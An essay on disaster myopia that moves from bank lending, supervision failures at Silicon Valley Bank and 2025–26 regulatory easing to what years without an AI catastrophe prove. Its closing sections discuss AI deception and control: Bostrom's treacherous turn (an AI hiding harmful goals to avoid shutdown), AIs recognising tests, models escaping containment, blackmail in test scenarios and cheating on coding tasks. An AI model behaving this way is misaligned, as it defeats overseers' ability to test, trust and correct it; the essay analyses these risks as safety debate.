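In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2009) used surveys of American households' finances from the 1960s onwards. They calculated the returns on shares over the lifetime of each household's head, and estimated how much weight people gave to recent and distant years. People who had experienced higher returns were more willing to take financial risks, were more likely to own shares and, if they did, put more of their money into them. The pattern remained after allowing for age, income, wealth and the year of the survey. For example, relatively few young households owned shares after the poor markets of the 1970s, but relatively many did after the boom of the 1990s.

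The crash of 2008 shows how such an experience fades. In Malmendier and Nagel's estimates, that year has a weight of 6.7% in the experience of someone aged 30 in 2009. American shares lost about 36% after inflation in 2008, which was 44.2 percentage points below their average yearly gain of 8.2%, so the crash lowered this person's experienced return by about 3 percentage points (0.067 × 44.2). That should reduce share ownership in this age group by about 6 percentage points, from about 20%. The weight of the crash falls to 3.8% when the person is 40 and to 1.7%, or about one-sixtieth, at 60, when it counts no more than an average year of that person's life.

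Disaster myopia requires fading of this kind, and in this model the influence of the crash halves roughly every fifteen years. People also give no weight to crashes from before they were born, so each generation has to learn from its own losses. The published version of *Depression Babies* reports that people who have experienced poor returns are also more pessimistic about future ones, which suggests that their beliefs change as well as their taste for risk. But this evidence comes from households choosing investments, and banks may behave differently because they have records, risk managers and staff of different ages.

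Professional lenders reacted similarly in Amsterdam in 1772. *Leverage and Beliefs* (Koudijs and Voth, 2016) studies what happened after a syndicate that had borrowed to speculate in English shares went bankrupt. Lenders protected themselves with a haircut, the gap between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan. With a haircut of 20%, a lender advances 80 guilders against shares worth 100 and is safe unless the shares fall by more than 20%.

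None of the syndicate's lenders lost money in the end, but they demanded much higher haircuts afterwards, while other lenders carried on largely as before. Koudijs and Voth found this in loan contracts from Dutch notarial archives. They also found that interest rates did not change, so the lenders' caution appeared only in the collateral they required.

The Amsterdam case is strong evidence that personal experience affects lending. All the lenders worked in the same market and could learn of the bankruptcy, but only those who had nearly lost money became much more careful. This difference may also explain why near misses often have little effect on a whole industry, as with the American banks that failed before and during 1984. However, the case doesn't show how long such caution lasts.

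Berger and Udell (2003) proposed in *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behaviour* that loan officers become worse at recognising bad loans as time passes since their bank's last bust. Managers, investors and supervisors also find it harder to judge the officers' work when few loans are going bad. Berger and Udell tested this on individual American banks between 1980 and 2000, and the results broadly supported it.

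The test is unusually relevant because it uses the time since each bank's own bust, which varies between banks in the same year. But a bank that has recovered from heavy losses also has more capital and fewer bad loans, so it might lend more freely even if its officers fully remembered the bust.

In *This Time Is the Same*, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz (2012) found that American banks whose shares did worst in 1998, after Russia's default, also tended to do worst in the crisis that began in 2007, and were more likely to fail. This suggests that painful experience does not make banks careful for long. The banks that did badly both times had tended to grow faster, borrow more and rely more on short-term funding. Keeping the same chief executives did not explain the pattern.

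Only nine years separated these crises, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. A lasting business model or culture of risk-taking fits better, and so does the incentive view if the banks' pay and funding stayed much the same. The banks might have taken even more risk without the experience of 1998, but whatever they learned from it was not enough to protect them.

### Too much fear after a disaster

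Just after a disaster, lenders can overestimate the danger. In *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk?*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues examined loans to American firms around 40 natural disasters between 1987 and 2017 that each caused more than $1 billion of damage. They focused on firms that did most of their business in neighbouring counties that the disaster had not hit. A disaster in one county does not make one much more likely in neighbouring counties over the following years, so banks had no obvious reason to charge these firms more.

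Banks nevertheless charged the neighbouring firms credit spreads about 6% higher than those of other firms, a difference of 0.13 percentage points, or $130,000 a year on a $100 million loan. Huang and colleagues found no sign that the neighbouring firms' businesses had weakened. The difference was larger when the disaster received more news coverage and when the loan officer lived in an affected state. It was smaller when more lenders shared the loan, which suggests that group decisions may reduce the bias.

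Like investors' fear of another 1929 or 1987, this fits the availability heuristic. It fits Guttentag and Herring's theory less well, because the extra charge faded within a year, whereas the theory describes a decline over decades. To show neglect, researchers would also have to find that lenders charged too little after many years without a disaster, and here the charge only fell from too high to normal.

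### Calm periods that did not end in crisis

Fading memories and calm markets do not seem to be enough to cause a banking crisis. By 1970 the Depression was about four decades in the past, and share prices had become much steadier than between the wars. Yet there were almost no banking crises in the 1950s and 1960s. For the years 1949 to 1972, Danielsson and colleagues' list of episodes contains only a crisis in Uruguay in 1971.

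Reinhart and Rogoff credit tight financial controls for the postwar calm. Another likely reason is that banks started the period with little lending on their books. Schularick and Taylor found that credit had collapsed in the 1930s and passed its pre-1940 level, relative to the size of the economy, only around 1970. This is consistent with Minsky's view, because an economy that starts with low debts can borrow for a long time before it becomes fragile.

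Crises returned in Britain in 1973 and in Spain and West Germany in 1977. In all three countries, volatility had been above its trend over the previous five years, so the crises did not follow unusual calm. A defender of disaster myopia could reply that people who remembered the 1930s had kept the controls in place, and that governments relaxed them as those memories faded. That is possible, but this explanation makes governments' memory at least as important as lenders' memory.

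More recent calm periods have also passed without a crisis. In June 2014 Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said she was concerned that low volatility might encourage risk-taking. In 2017 the VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect in American shares, had its lowest yearly average on record, about 11. No American banking crisis followed within five years of either date. The turmoil of March 2020 began with a pandemic, and Silicon Valley Bank did not fail until 2023.

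These cases are weak evidence against a link between calm and crises. If the calm of 2017 had doubled the yearly chance of a crisis from 3% to 6%, the chance of five years without one would still have been 73%. For the same reason, the crisis that followed the calm of 2004–2006 is also weak evidence for a link.

### Time since the last crisis

Danielsson and colleagues' model partly tests whether danger grows with the time since the last crisis, because it includes the share of recent years in which a crisis began. By its estimates, one crisis in the past five years lowers the odds of another by about 79%, and one in the past ten years lowers them by about 64%. A yearly chance of 3% would fall to about 0.6% in the first case and 1.1% in the second.

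Countries therefore seem safer soon after a crisis, and the protection seems to weaken over the first decade. Disaster myopia predicts this, but so do simpler explanations. Many crises last for several years, and historians are unlikely to record a new one before the old one ends. After a crisis, weak banks have closed or found new capital, borrowers have reduced their debts, and governments have often tightened the rules. Guttentag and Herring's theory also implies that the fortieth quiet year is more dangerous than the fifteenth, but the estimates provide little evidence about later decades and don't show this.

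Argentina had banking crises in 1989, 1995 and 2001. In the five years before each crisis, volatility averaged between five and seven points below its trend, which fits the claim that crises follow unusual calm. Argentina's record does not fit the claim that crises come when people have forgotten the last one, because lenders can hardly have forgotten a crisis after only six years.

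## Do regulators forget too?

The rules that governments tighten after a crisis protect banks only while officials keep and enforce them. Supervisors should see rare dangers more clearly than bankers do if bankers miss them because of how they are paid, but not if bankers miss them because people forget past crises.

### Why supervisors may share the bias

Guttentag and Herring pointed out that supervisors traditionally judge a bank by its current condition. By that standard, a bank that has lent far too much to one country looks healthy until the country stops paying. A supervisor who wants it to lend less must choose a definition of exposure and find the legal authority to limit it. The bank can reply that a default is very unlikely, and the supervisor can't prove otherwise. If the bank gives in and no default follows, the supervisor will seem to have made it turn down good business needlessly.

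Guttentag and Herring expected supervisors to share bankers' myopia in optimistic times. American agencies did not start measuring banks' lending to each country in a uniform way, or making sure that directors saw the largest figures, until the loans had become very large. Between 1978 and 1981, a sharp rise in interest rates brought the country's savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders) to the brink of insolvency, but their federal supervisor didn't begin to develop a similar approach to interest-rate risk until 1984. Guttentag and Herring still thought supervisors could resist the bias better than banks if they organised their work around rare shocks and set limits on exposure.

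In a 2009 model by the economist Joshua Aizenman, people don't know how likely a crisis is and learn from experience. Each year without a crisis lowers their estimate, so they want less regulation. They pay for the rules every year but never see the crises that the rules prevent.

An example with invented numbers shows where such learning goes wrong. Suppose a crisis costs 20% of a year's output, and rules cut its yearly chance by three quarters, from 4% to 1%. The rules are then worth 0.6% of output a year (3% of 20%) and cost 0.3%. If 25 quiet years lead voters to halve their estimate of the risk without rules to 2%, the rules seem to be worth only 0.3%, and one more quiet year makes repeal look better than keeping them. But those years were quiet partly because of the rules, so they are weak evidence about the risk without them. A voter who allowed for this would lower the estimate only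 to about 3.2% and would still want the rules.

In a 2018 study, International Monetary Fund economist Jihad Dagher looked for such cycles in ten famous booms and busts since the eighteenth century. He found that governments repeatedly loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash, and that the new rules did not always survive the next boom. Because Dagher chose episodes that ended in a crash, his study can't show how often governments loosen rules without a crash following. Tight controls accompanied the quiet decades after 1945, so a long calm doesn't lead to quick repeal everywhere.

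Lobbying, as well as forgetting, may cause these cycles. Haldane (2013), in *Why institutions matter (more than ever)*, described a financial boom as a struggle between generations. Banks, borrowers, and owners of houses and shares gain from the boom and lobby to keep it going. The losers are often young or not yet born. Haldane also found that British credit cycles over the past century lasted 8 to 20 years from peak to peak, compared with 2 to 8 years for ordinary business cycles. A politician or official may therefore spend a whole career in one phase of the credit cycle.

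### Haldane's two views of officials

In his 2009 speech on stress tests, Haldane said that the official sector was "just as likely to succumb" to the biases that long periods of calm produce. He admitted that the tests the authorities had required relied too heavily on the Golden Decade before 2007. Yet he proposed that the authorities should design the stress scenarios, partly because they "ought to be more immune to disaster myopia".

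These statements conflict unless officials have some advantage that they weren't using before 2007. One possible advantage is pay, since officials don't lose bonuses for choosing a frightening scenario. Haldane's 2013 speech suggests another, institutional memory. He argued that the Bank of England's experience of some 320 years of financial crises should help it doubt claims that the next boom is different. But the Bank was already 313 years old in 2007, so it had nearly all of this experience before the crisis. A better defence is that it didn't supervise individual banks then, and that Parliament has since given it that job and a committee to protect the whole financial system. These changes give officials a duty to look for rare dangers, but can't ensure that they will imagine the right ones.

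### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the investors who backed them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low and its customers had plenty of cash. Most of their deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds.

Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds then pay more. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its value if the market rate rises to 4%. A bank with $100 of assets, half of them in such bonds, would lose about $10, which could be all its capital. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about 2.5 percentage points between the end of 2021 and early March 2023.

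On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, by comparison, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. State regulators closed SVB on the morning of March 10.

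The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work seven weeks later. Its supervisors had focused on the wrong interest-rate risk. *Additional Topics*, part of that review, says that an internal risk report for 2021 concentrated on the effects of low interest rates and left rising rates off its list of top risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that even the Federal Reserve's severe stress scenario for 2022 assumed that government bond rates would fall to very low levels. SVB's bonds would have gained value in that scenario.

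Rising interest rates had ruined lenders with long-term assets and short-term deposits around 1980, about 40 years before the same shock hit SVB. A similar gap separated the defaults of the 1930s from the lending boom of the 1970s. The length of the gap fits disaster myopia well, but the Federal Reserve had put the danger in writing more recently, in its 2010 guidance on interest-rate risk. As with the Medici's rule against lending to princes, people had a written warning and didn't act on it.

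### What supervisors saw and did not act on

Supervisors had noticed many of SVB's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. SVB had exceeded its own limits for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners recorded problems with how it handled that risk, but they passed these on as advice or spoken remarks rather than formal findings. In 2022 they postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk to the third quarter of 2023.

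The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that supervisors kept the bank's management rating at "satisfactory" because profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet caused losses. The review calls this a backward-looking perspective, which is almost exactly the habit Guttentag and Herring criticised in 1986. A new and larger team found serious faults in late 2021 but hesitated to downgrade a bank that colleagues had approved a few months earlier.

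By 2022 a lack of information was no longer the main problem. A special report in June listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised bond losses relative to capital. At the end of August, the bank's own stress test showed it was about $18 billion short of the cash it might need within 30 days. SVB called this an "operational" shortfall, meaning it owned enough bonds but couldn't turn them into cash fast enough, and supervisors accepted the description. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but SVB failed before they delivered it. On February 14, 2023, 24 days before the failure, staff used SVB as an example when they briefed the Federal Reserve's governors on rising rates. As next steps, they proposed training for examiners and articles to raise awareness in the industry.

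SVB's managers behaved more as the incentive view predicts. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. In 2022 they removed hedges against rising interest rates to protect profits if rates fell. When internal models showed too much risk, they changed the models' assumptions. The supervisors had no such bonuses and still reacted too slowly, so bonuses can't be the whole explanation. But supervisors have other incentives to wait, because acting early requires evidence and colleagues' agreement, and they can share the blame if they wait.

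### Misjudgement, weak enforcement or changed rules

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve loosened its own rules in 2019. Without these changes, according to the Federal Reserve, SVB would have taken its first official stress test in 2020 instead of 2024. It would also have had to hold enough liquid assets to cover the withdrawals expected in a bad month, and it would have been slightly short by March 2022 and about $14 billion short by February 2023. An extra $14 billion in liquid assets wouldn't have stopped a run of more than $100 billion, but a public shortfall a year earlier might have forced the bank to change course.

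The old capital rules would have helped less. They would have counted SVB's losses on bonds it was prepared to sell, reducing its main capital ratio from 12.1% to a still comfortable 10.4%. But they would have ignored its losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, which were about $15 billion before tax at the end of 2022, more than the $13.7 billion of capital in the ratio. The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure, because anyone could see from the bank's regulatory filings that it was probably insolvent at market prices.

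Kupiec's argument is strong on capital and stress tests but too sweeping on liquidity. The Federal Reserve's review also argues that supervision became less assertive with the changes of 2018 and 2019, and that examiners felt they needed more evidence before acting. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) disputes this, describing the supervisors as "plenty assertive", but about compliance and risks that didn't matter much.

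Misjudgement best explains supervisors' failures up to 2021, when few of them seem to have considered a rapid rise in interest rates. The Federal Reserve's inspector general concluded that examiners should have looked more closely at that risk (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). From mid-2022, weak enforcement mattered more, because supervisors knew about the losses and the shortage of cash. They still misjudged how quickly depositors could leave, and nobody had planned for it to happen within two days.

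The argument over blame for the 2023 bank failures continues. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as rushed and limited in scope. Bowman has said the central bank took its "eye off the ball", according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Critics wrote in a February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the new review might shift blame away from deregulation that Bowman had voted for. A June letter, also from the committee, objected to Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 changes. The first review has a similar weakness, because Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, led it and favoured stricter rules.

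### Remedies that do not rely on memory

If people can't keep a rare danger in mind, rules might still guard against it. One method is the reverse stress test, which starts from a bank's failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. For the bank with half its assets in ten-year bonds, one such event is a rise of two and a half percentage points in interest rates. The test can reveal this danger even if nobody thinks such a rise is likely, which avoids the main weakness of tests that begin with a scenario.

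Haldane recommended reverse tests in 2009 as part of a five-point plan. The authorities would set extreme scenarios, and all banks would regularly run the same ones so that their results could be compared. The authorities would then include the banks' responses in the test, since many banks selling the same assets would make the crisis worse. Executives would have to explain what they intended to do about the results, which banks would publish. The last two steps address the problem the banker had described to Haldane, that nobody had a reason to show management a severe test.

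Capital buffers that rise in booms are another remedy. Under the international Basel guidelines, officials compare a country's ratio of credit to GDP with its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero until the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend, then rises steadily to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets counted according to their riskiness) at 10 points. Officials lower the buffer when trouble comes, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Credit growth is a sensible trigger because it helps to predict crises. But officials may overrule the guideline, so the buffer still depends on their judgement during a boom. The United States kept its buffer at zero throughout the low-rate years in which SVB tripled in size.

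Legislators can also make rules hard to repeal. The American law that separated commercial from investment banking lasted from 1933 to 1999, although regulators had weakened it before then. By contrast, Congress loosened parts of its 2010 reforms after only eight years. But durable rules also preserve mistakes. American limits on deposit interest, also from the 1930s, were still in force when inflation rose in the 1970s, and they drove savers into money market funds. Those funds suffered a run in 2008.

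### Whether the remedies work

Making banks set aside extra reserves, or buffers, in good years seems to soften a crisis more than it prevents one. The best evidence comes from Spain, where banks had to do this from 2000. Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena, José-Luis Peydró and Jesús Saurina found that when the crisis came, firms whose banks had a buffer one percentage point larger received about 9 percentage points more credit. But the reserves did not stop Spain's property boom and were far too small to cover the losses that followed.

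Long-lived institutions may also act sooner. Haldane cites an International Monetary Fund study that found countries used such tools more promptly when their central bank had an important role. That is only a correlation, and countries with capable central banks may differ in other ways.

Dowd (2015), in *Central Bank Stress Tests*, argues against stress tests because they usually depend on one fairly mild scenario and an easy pass mark, and because a central bank can't announce that the banking system is weak without causing the panic it wants to prevent. In 2002 a team led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz tested the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac against a decade-long slump and put their chance of failure at almost zero. The government had to take them over six years later. In August 2008 the International Monetary Fund tested Iceland's banks and found them resilient,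 although their assets had grown from 100% to 900% of GDP in about three years. They collapsed that October.

These cases show that a stress test can give false comfort, but not that every test does. A test that persuades people to stop worrying when they shouldn't may be worse than no test. In 2009 American officials tested the country's nineteen largest banks and found that ten needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. Announcing this helped to calm the markets. Dowd calls the British test of 2014 mild because it assumed that output would fall by only 3.2%, but it also assumed a 35% fall in house prices.

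Dowd's argument about uniformity is harder to answer. If all banks must satisfy the same official models, they will share the same blind spots and may try to sell the same assets in a crisis. The American scenario with falling interest rates shows how an official blind spot can arise. More varied scenarios and reverse tests would reduce this problem, but not the expense of testing. Managers at one large American bank told Dowd that the test had overwhelmed their staff and computer systems, and that the bank took more risk to recover the cost, though one bank's complaint is weak evidence.

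Guttentag and Herring thought capital requirements had a similar weakness. In 1985 many American banks sold their headquarters at a profit to meet a new requirement. A bank that sold a building for $3 million after recording it at $1 million added $2 million to its official capital, before tax, but was no better able to bear a loss. Banks can also offset extra capital by taking more risk. Regulators tend to demand capital against a danger only after it has struck, so Guttentag and Herring preferred limits set in advance.

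### The easing of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 American regulators reduced the capital that the largest banks must hold against their total assets, regardless of how risky those assets are. They estimated that the requirement would fall by less than 2% for the parent companies but by more than a quarter for their main banking subsidiaries. They argued that the old rule required as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, which discouraged banks from trading government bonds even when the market was badly short of buyers.

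Regulators then turned to a wider rewrite of the capital rules. Their 2023 proposal would have raised the largest banks' requirements by about 16%, and supporters of the rewrite consider it far too strict. Barr, who remained on the Federal Reserve's board, dissented. According to CryptoSlate, he warned that capital requirements were falling significantly, that liquidity requirements might follow, and that the Fed had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%.

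In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for banks' main capital requirements from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. It reasoned that some large banks had become less important to the financial system and that new rules would measure risk better. British banks had also just passed a stress test in which output fell by 5% and interest rates rose to 8%. But political pressure was strong too. In July the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, had called regulation a "boot on the neck" of business.

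The timing looks odd, because the Bank of England said in the same report that risks to financial stability had increased during 2025. The Bank could answer that the benchmark is a long-run level and that it had kept its countercyclical buffer, which is designed for booms, at 2%. It also cited specific changes in the banks and the rules, which outsiders can check, and not just the time that had passed since 2008.

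Officials are less likely to have forgotten why the rules exist than critics of the American changes suggest, because the easing began only two years after the bank failures of 2023, when many of the same officials were still in office. Those failures were the second, third and fourth largest in American history, according to the February letter to Bowman. The officials remembered them but disagreed about the cause. Some blamed distracted supervisors and saw little reason to keep stricter capital rules. Others blamed the deregulation of 2018 and 2019 and thought the easing repeated that mistake.

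## What years without a major AI disaster can show

Unlike the officials who eased bank rules in 2025, who had recent failures to argue about, people debating AI are arguing about failures that haven't happened. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. No AI system has yet caused a major disaster, meaning an event that kills a great many people or does as much damage as a large banking crisis. Optimists take these years without a disaster as evidence of safety, much as lenders did with the Great Moderation.

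### The optimists' case

Some of the pessimists' predictions failed. In August 2025 David Sacks, then a White House special adviser on AI and crypto, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported. He was referring to predictions of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Sacks wrote in a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* that the leading models instead had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another, though he added that this could change. In September 2026 he still thought the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

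Close competition is good evidence that no company's model had taken off by 2025. Sacks also wrote that people had to prompt models heavily and check their output repeatedly, but that claim was outdated by late 2026, when AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

El Louadi (2025) made a longer version of the argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to redesign itself would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each version building a better one. El Louadi found no example in the sixty years since. He wrote that human researchers had devised every major advance of 2023–25, and that performance had improved smoothly as companies used more computing power. He added that yearly spending on research had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on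 MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The exam scores are weak evidence of a slowdown, because nobody can score above 100. A model that goes from 60 to 76.1 eliminates 40% of its errors, and one that goes from 88 to 91.6 eliminates 30%, which is not much less. The claim about human researchers is also weaker now, because AI did a growing share of the leading companies' research in 2026, though this is not yet the runaway process Good described. El Louadi conceded that data up to 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration.

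Optimists can also point to alarms that now look excessive, but one such case shows little about whether the risk was judged badly. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would misuse its language model GPT-2, so it released the more capable versions gradually, a "staged release" that Shevlane studied in a doctoral dissertation at Oxford. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, and no great harm followed. But a precaution against a harm that has a 10% chance of happening will look unnecessary nine times out of ten, even when the risk was judged correctly.

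Another argument is that companies find and fix faults after releasing a product. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that cars and planes became safe this way and that AI is becoming safe the same way. They write that OpenAI's models became far better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and patched them. El Louadi goes further, saying that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but he gives no figures.

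The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely much less on the years without a disaster. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI does good or harm only when people put it to use, which takes time because firms must build products, retrain staff and change their rules. They therefore expect slow effects even if the technology improves quickly. When GPT-5 disappointed many users and some of them adopted this view, Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it, because no single disappointment or breakthrough is evidence for or against it. They also argue that people can control an AI by limiting what it can do, even if its goals differ from their own.

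*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike past technologies. Slow adoption also does little to stop criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. In 2025 Narayanan thought the world was "in a pretty good place" on cybersecurity. A year later he and Kapoor wrote that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

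### What four quiet years can rule out

Statisticians often rule out a rate if it would produce a record this quiet less than 5% of the time. After n years without an event, the highest yearly risk that survives this test is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table shows the result, along with the chance of so quiet a record if the true yearly risk is 1% or 5%.

| Quiet years | Highest yearly risk not ruled out | Chance of this record at 1% | Chance of this record at 5% |
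|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 96% | 81% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 60% |
| 30 | 10% | 74% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 0.6% |

Four years without a major AI disaster therefore can't rule out a yearly risk of 53%. This doesn't make 53% plausible, but rejecting it requires a reason beyond the lack of a disaster in those four years.

Most people who disagree about AI have much lower yearly risks in mind, and the record does little to show which of them is right. Four years without a major disaster are only about 1.2 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1% as if it is 5% (0.96/0.81). Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at 54%.

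The record is strong evidence against extreme forecasts. If the chance of a disaster were 50% each year, four years would pass without one only about 6% of the time. Someone who in 2022 gave that forecast a 10% probability, and gave a yearly risk of 1% the other 90%, should now give the 50% forecast a probability of less than 1%.

But few pessimists made forecasts of that kind. *AI 2027*, a scenario that El Louadi criticises, has superhuman AI arriving around 2027, so it too predicted a quiet 2025. In a 2025 book that El Louadi and Barnett and colleagues both attack, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict catastrophe if anyone builds a superintelligence. Nobody has built one, so the quiet years don't test their prediction.

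People have had an enormous number of conversations with AI, and none has ended in catastrophe. This shows that the risk per conversation is tiny, but the risk per year could still be large, because next year will also bring an enormous number of conversations. If people use AI equally often every year and each use carries the same risk, the calculation again does not rule out a 53% chance of disaster next year. If use doubles each year, next year will contain slightly more conversations than the past four years together, and even a 96% chance cannot be ruled out.

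### Growing capability and small failures

These calculations assume that the danger stays the same, but AI models become more capable every year. In one invented example, the yearly risk of a disaster stays at 0.5%. In another, it starts at 0.5% and doubles each year as the models improve, reaching 4% in the fourth year. The chance of four years without a disaster is 98% in the first example and 93% in the second, so such a record is only weak evidence that the risk is constant. Yet the chance of a disaster in the following four years is 2% if the risk stays constant and 81% if it keeps doubling.

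The record would be much stronger evidence if small failures normally came before large ones. Suppose there are thirty serious accidents for every disaster. A yearly disaster risk of 5% then implies 1.5 serious accidents a year, and a risk of 1% implies 0.3. Four years without a serious accident would be about 120 times as likely at the lower risk, whereas four years without a disaster are only 1.2 times as likely.

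But counting accidents can also make the record look worse. Six serious accidents in four years would favour the 5% risk by almost as much, and AI has had some incidents. In 2026, for example, several companies' models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Such events belong in the count only if they resemble the early stages of a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail in test scenarios and cheating on coding tasks as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is rare and recognisably human.

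In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, disagree about whether warnings will come first. Narayanan expects gradual change, and says that if no warning comes, the most likely reason is that people weren't measuring the right things. Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly to develop better AI. Its effects would then build up inside a few firms and reach everyone else within a few years, with little time to respond.

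Narayanan also thinks that some safety measures make warnings less likely. If weak models spread widely, society can build defences against them and strengthen those defences as models improve. If companies lock every model away, the first one to escape may be very powerful. Years without a disaster while models are locked away are weak evidence about what would happen if one escaped, just as quiet years under strict banking rules are weak evidence about how banks would fare without those rules.

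### Bostrom's warning about a good record

A safety record could also mislead people if an AI system behaves well only while it is weak. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how this might happen. AI spreads through cars, trains and weapons, with occasional fatal accidents. Better software makes the accidents rarer, and people conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Researchers then build a more general AI and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. Because it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, they release it, and it then turns against them.

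Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and he gives two main ways it could happen. An AI with harmful goals might understand that people would shut it down if it revealed them, and cooperate until it was too strong to stop. An AI could also become dangerous without having planned to deceive anyone. In his example, an AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it is helpful, because that is the only way it can please him. Later it becomes clever enough to see that it could please him more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain.

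Under Bayes' rule, evidence supports one theory over another only if it is more likely under that theory. Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 10% chance of being treacherous. If a treacherous AI and a safe one would both pass every test, a thousand passes should leave that estimate at 10%. Russell's chicken had better evidence, because its regular meals were a good sign that it would be fed the next day.

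Bostrom also anticipated the optimists' argument. In his story, anyone still worried about AI has to contend with a history of alarmists "being repeatedly proven wrong", and Sacks wrote something close to this eleven years later. But people would make the same argument if AI really were safe, so Bostrom's prediction is not evidence against the argument.

Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning makes reassuring evidence impossible. They write that a coworker's homemade cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They are criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory can't be tested until it is too late if it predicts nothing about today's systems.

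The objection shows that a story isn't enough reason to be confident of a treacherous turn, but it doesn't show that the turn is unlikely. A claim can be hard to test and still be true, and the opposite claim, that AI will stay friendly once it is powerful enough to do otherwise, is just as hard to test on weak systems. The cookie example also relies on long experience of coworkers, very few of whom poison anyone, and nobody has comparable experience of machines more capable than people.

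Passing tests can be reassuring evidence if treacherous AIs make mistakes. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because lies soon become complicated to maintain. The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* notes that people call his alternative a "sordid stumble". If he is right and each test has a 10% chance of exposing a treacherous AI, such an AI would pass twenty independent tests only about 12% of the time. Twenty passes should then lower the 10% suspicion to about 1.3%. But the tests are not independent if the AI can recognise them, because whatever gets it through one will get it through the others. Nor would the tests expose an AI that sincerely wants to please its sponsor, because it has nothing to hide until it discovers that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would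 achieve its goal.

Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp line between weak and powerful AI. They compare systems in between to Microsoft, which no one could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. Such systems would sometimes be able to resist control, and people could learn from those cases. This is a good answer if AI spends years at that stage, but a poor one if the stage lasts only a few months or if the systems don't resist until they are more powerful.

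### Evidence other than the absence of disaster

Anyone who would become more worried about AI after an incident has to become at least a little less worried after a year without one. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and would raise this to 50% after a certain kind of incident, which has a 5% chance of happening this year. If the year passes without one, the estimate has to fall to about 7.9%, because the two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%.

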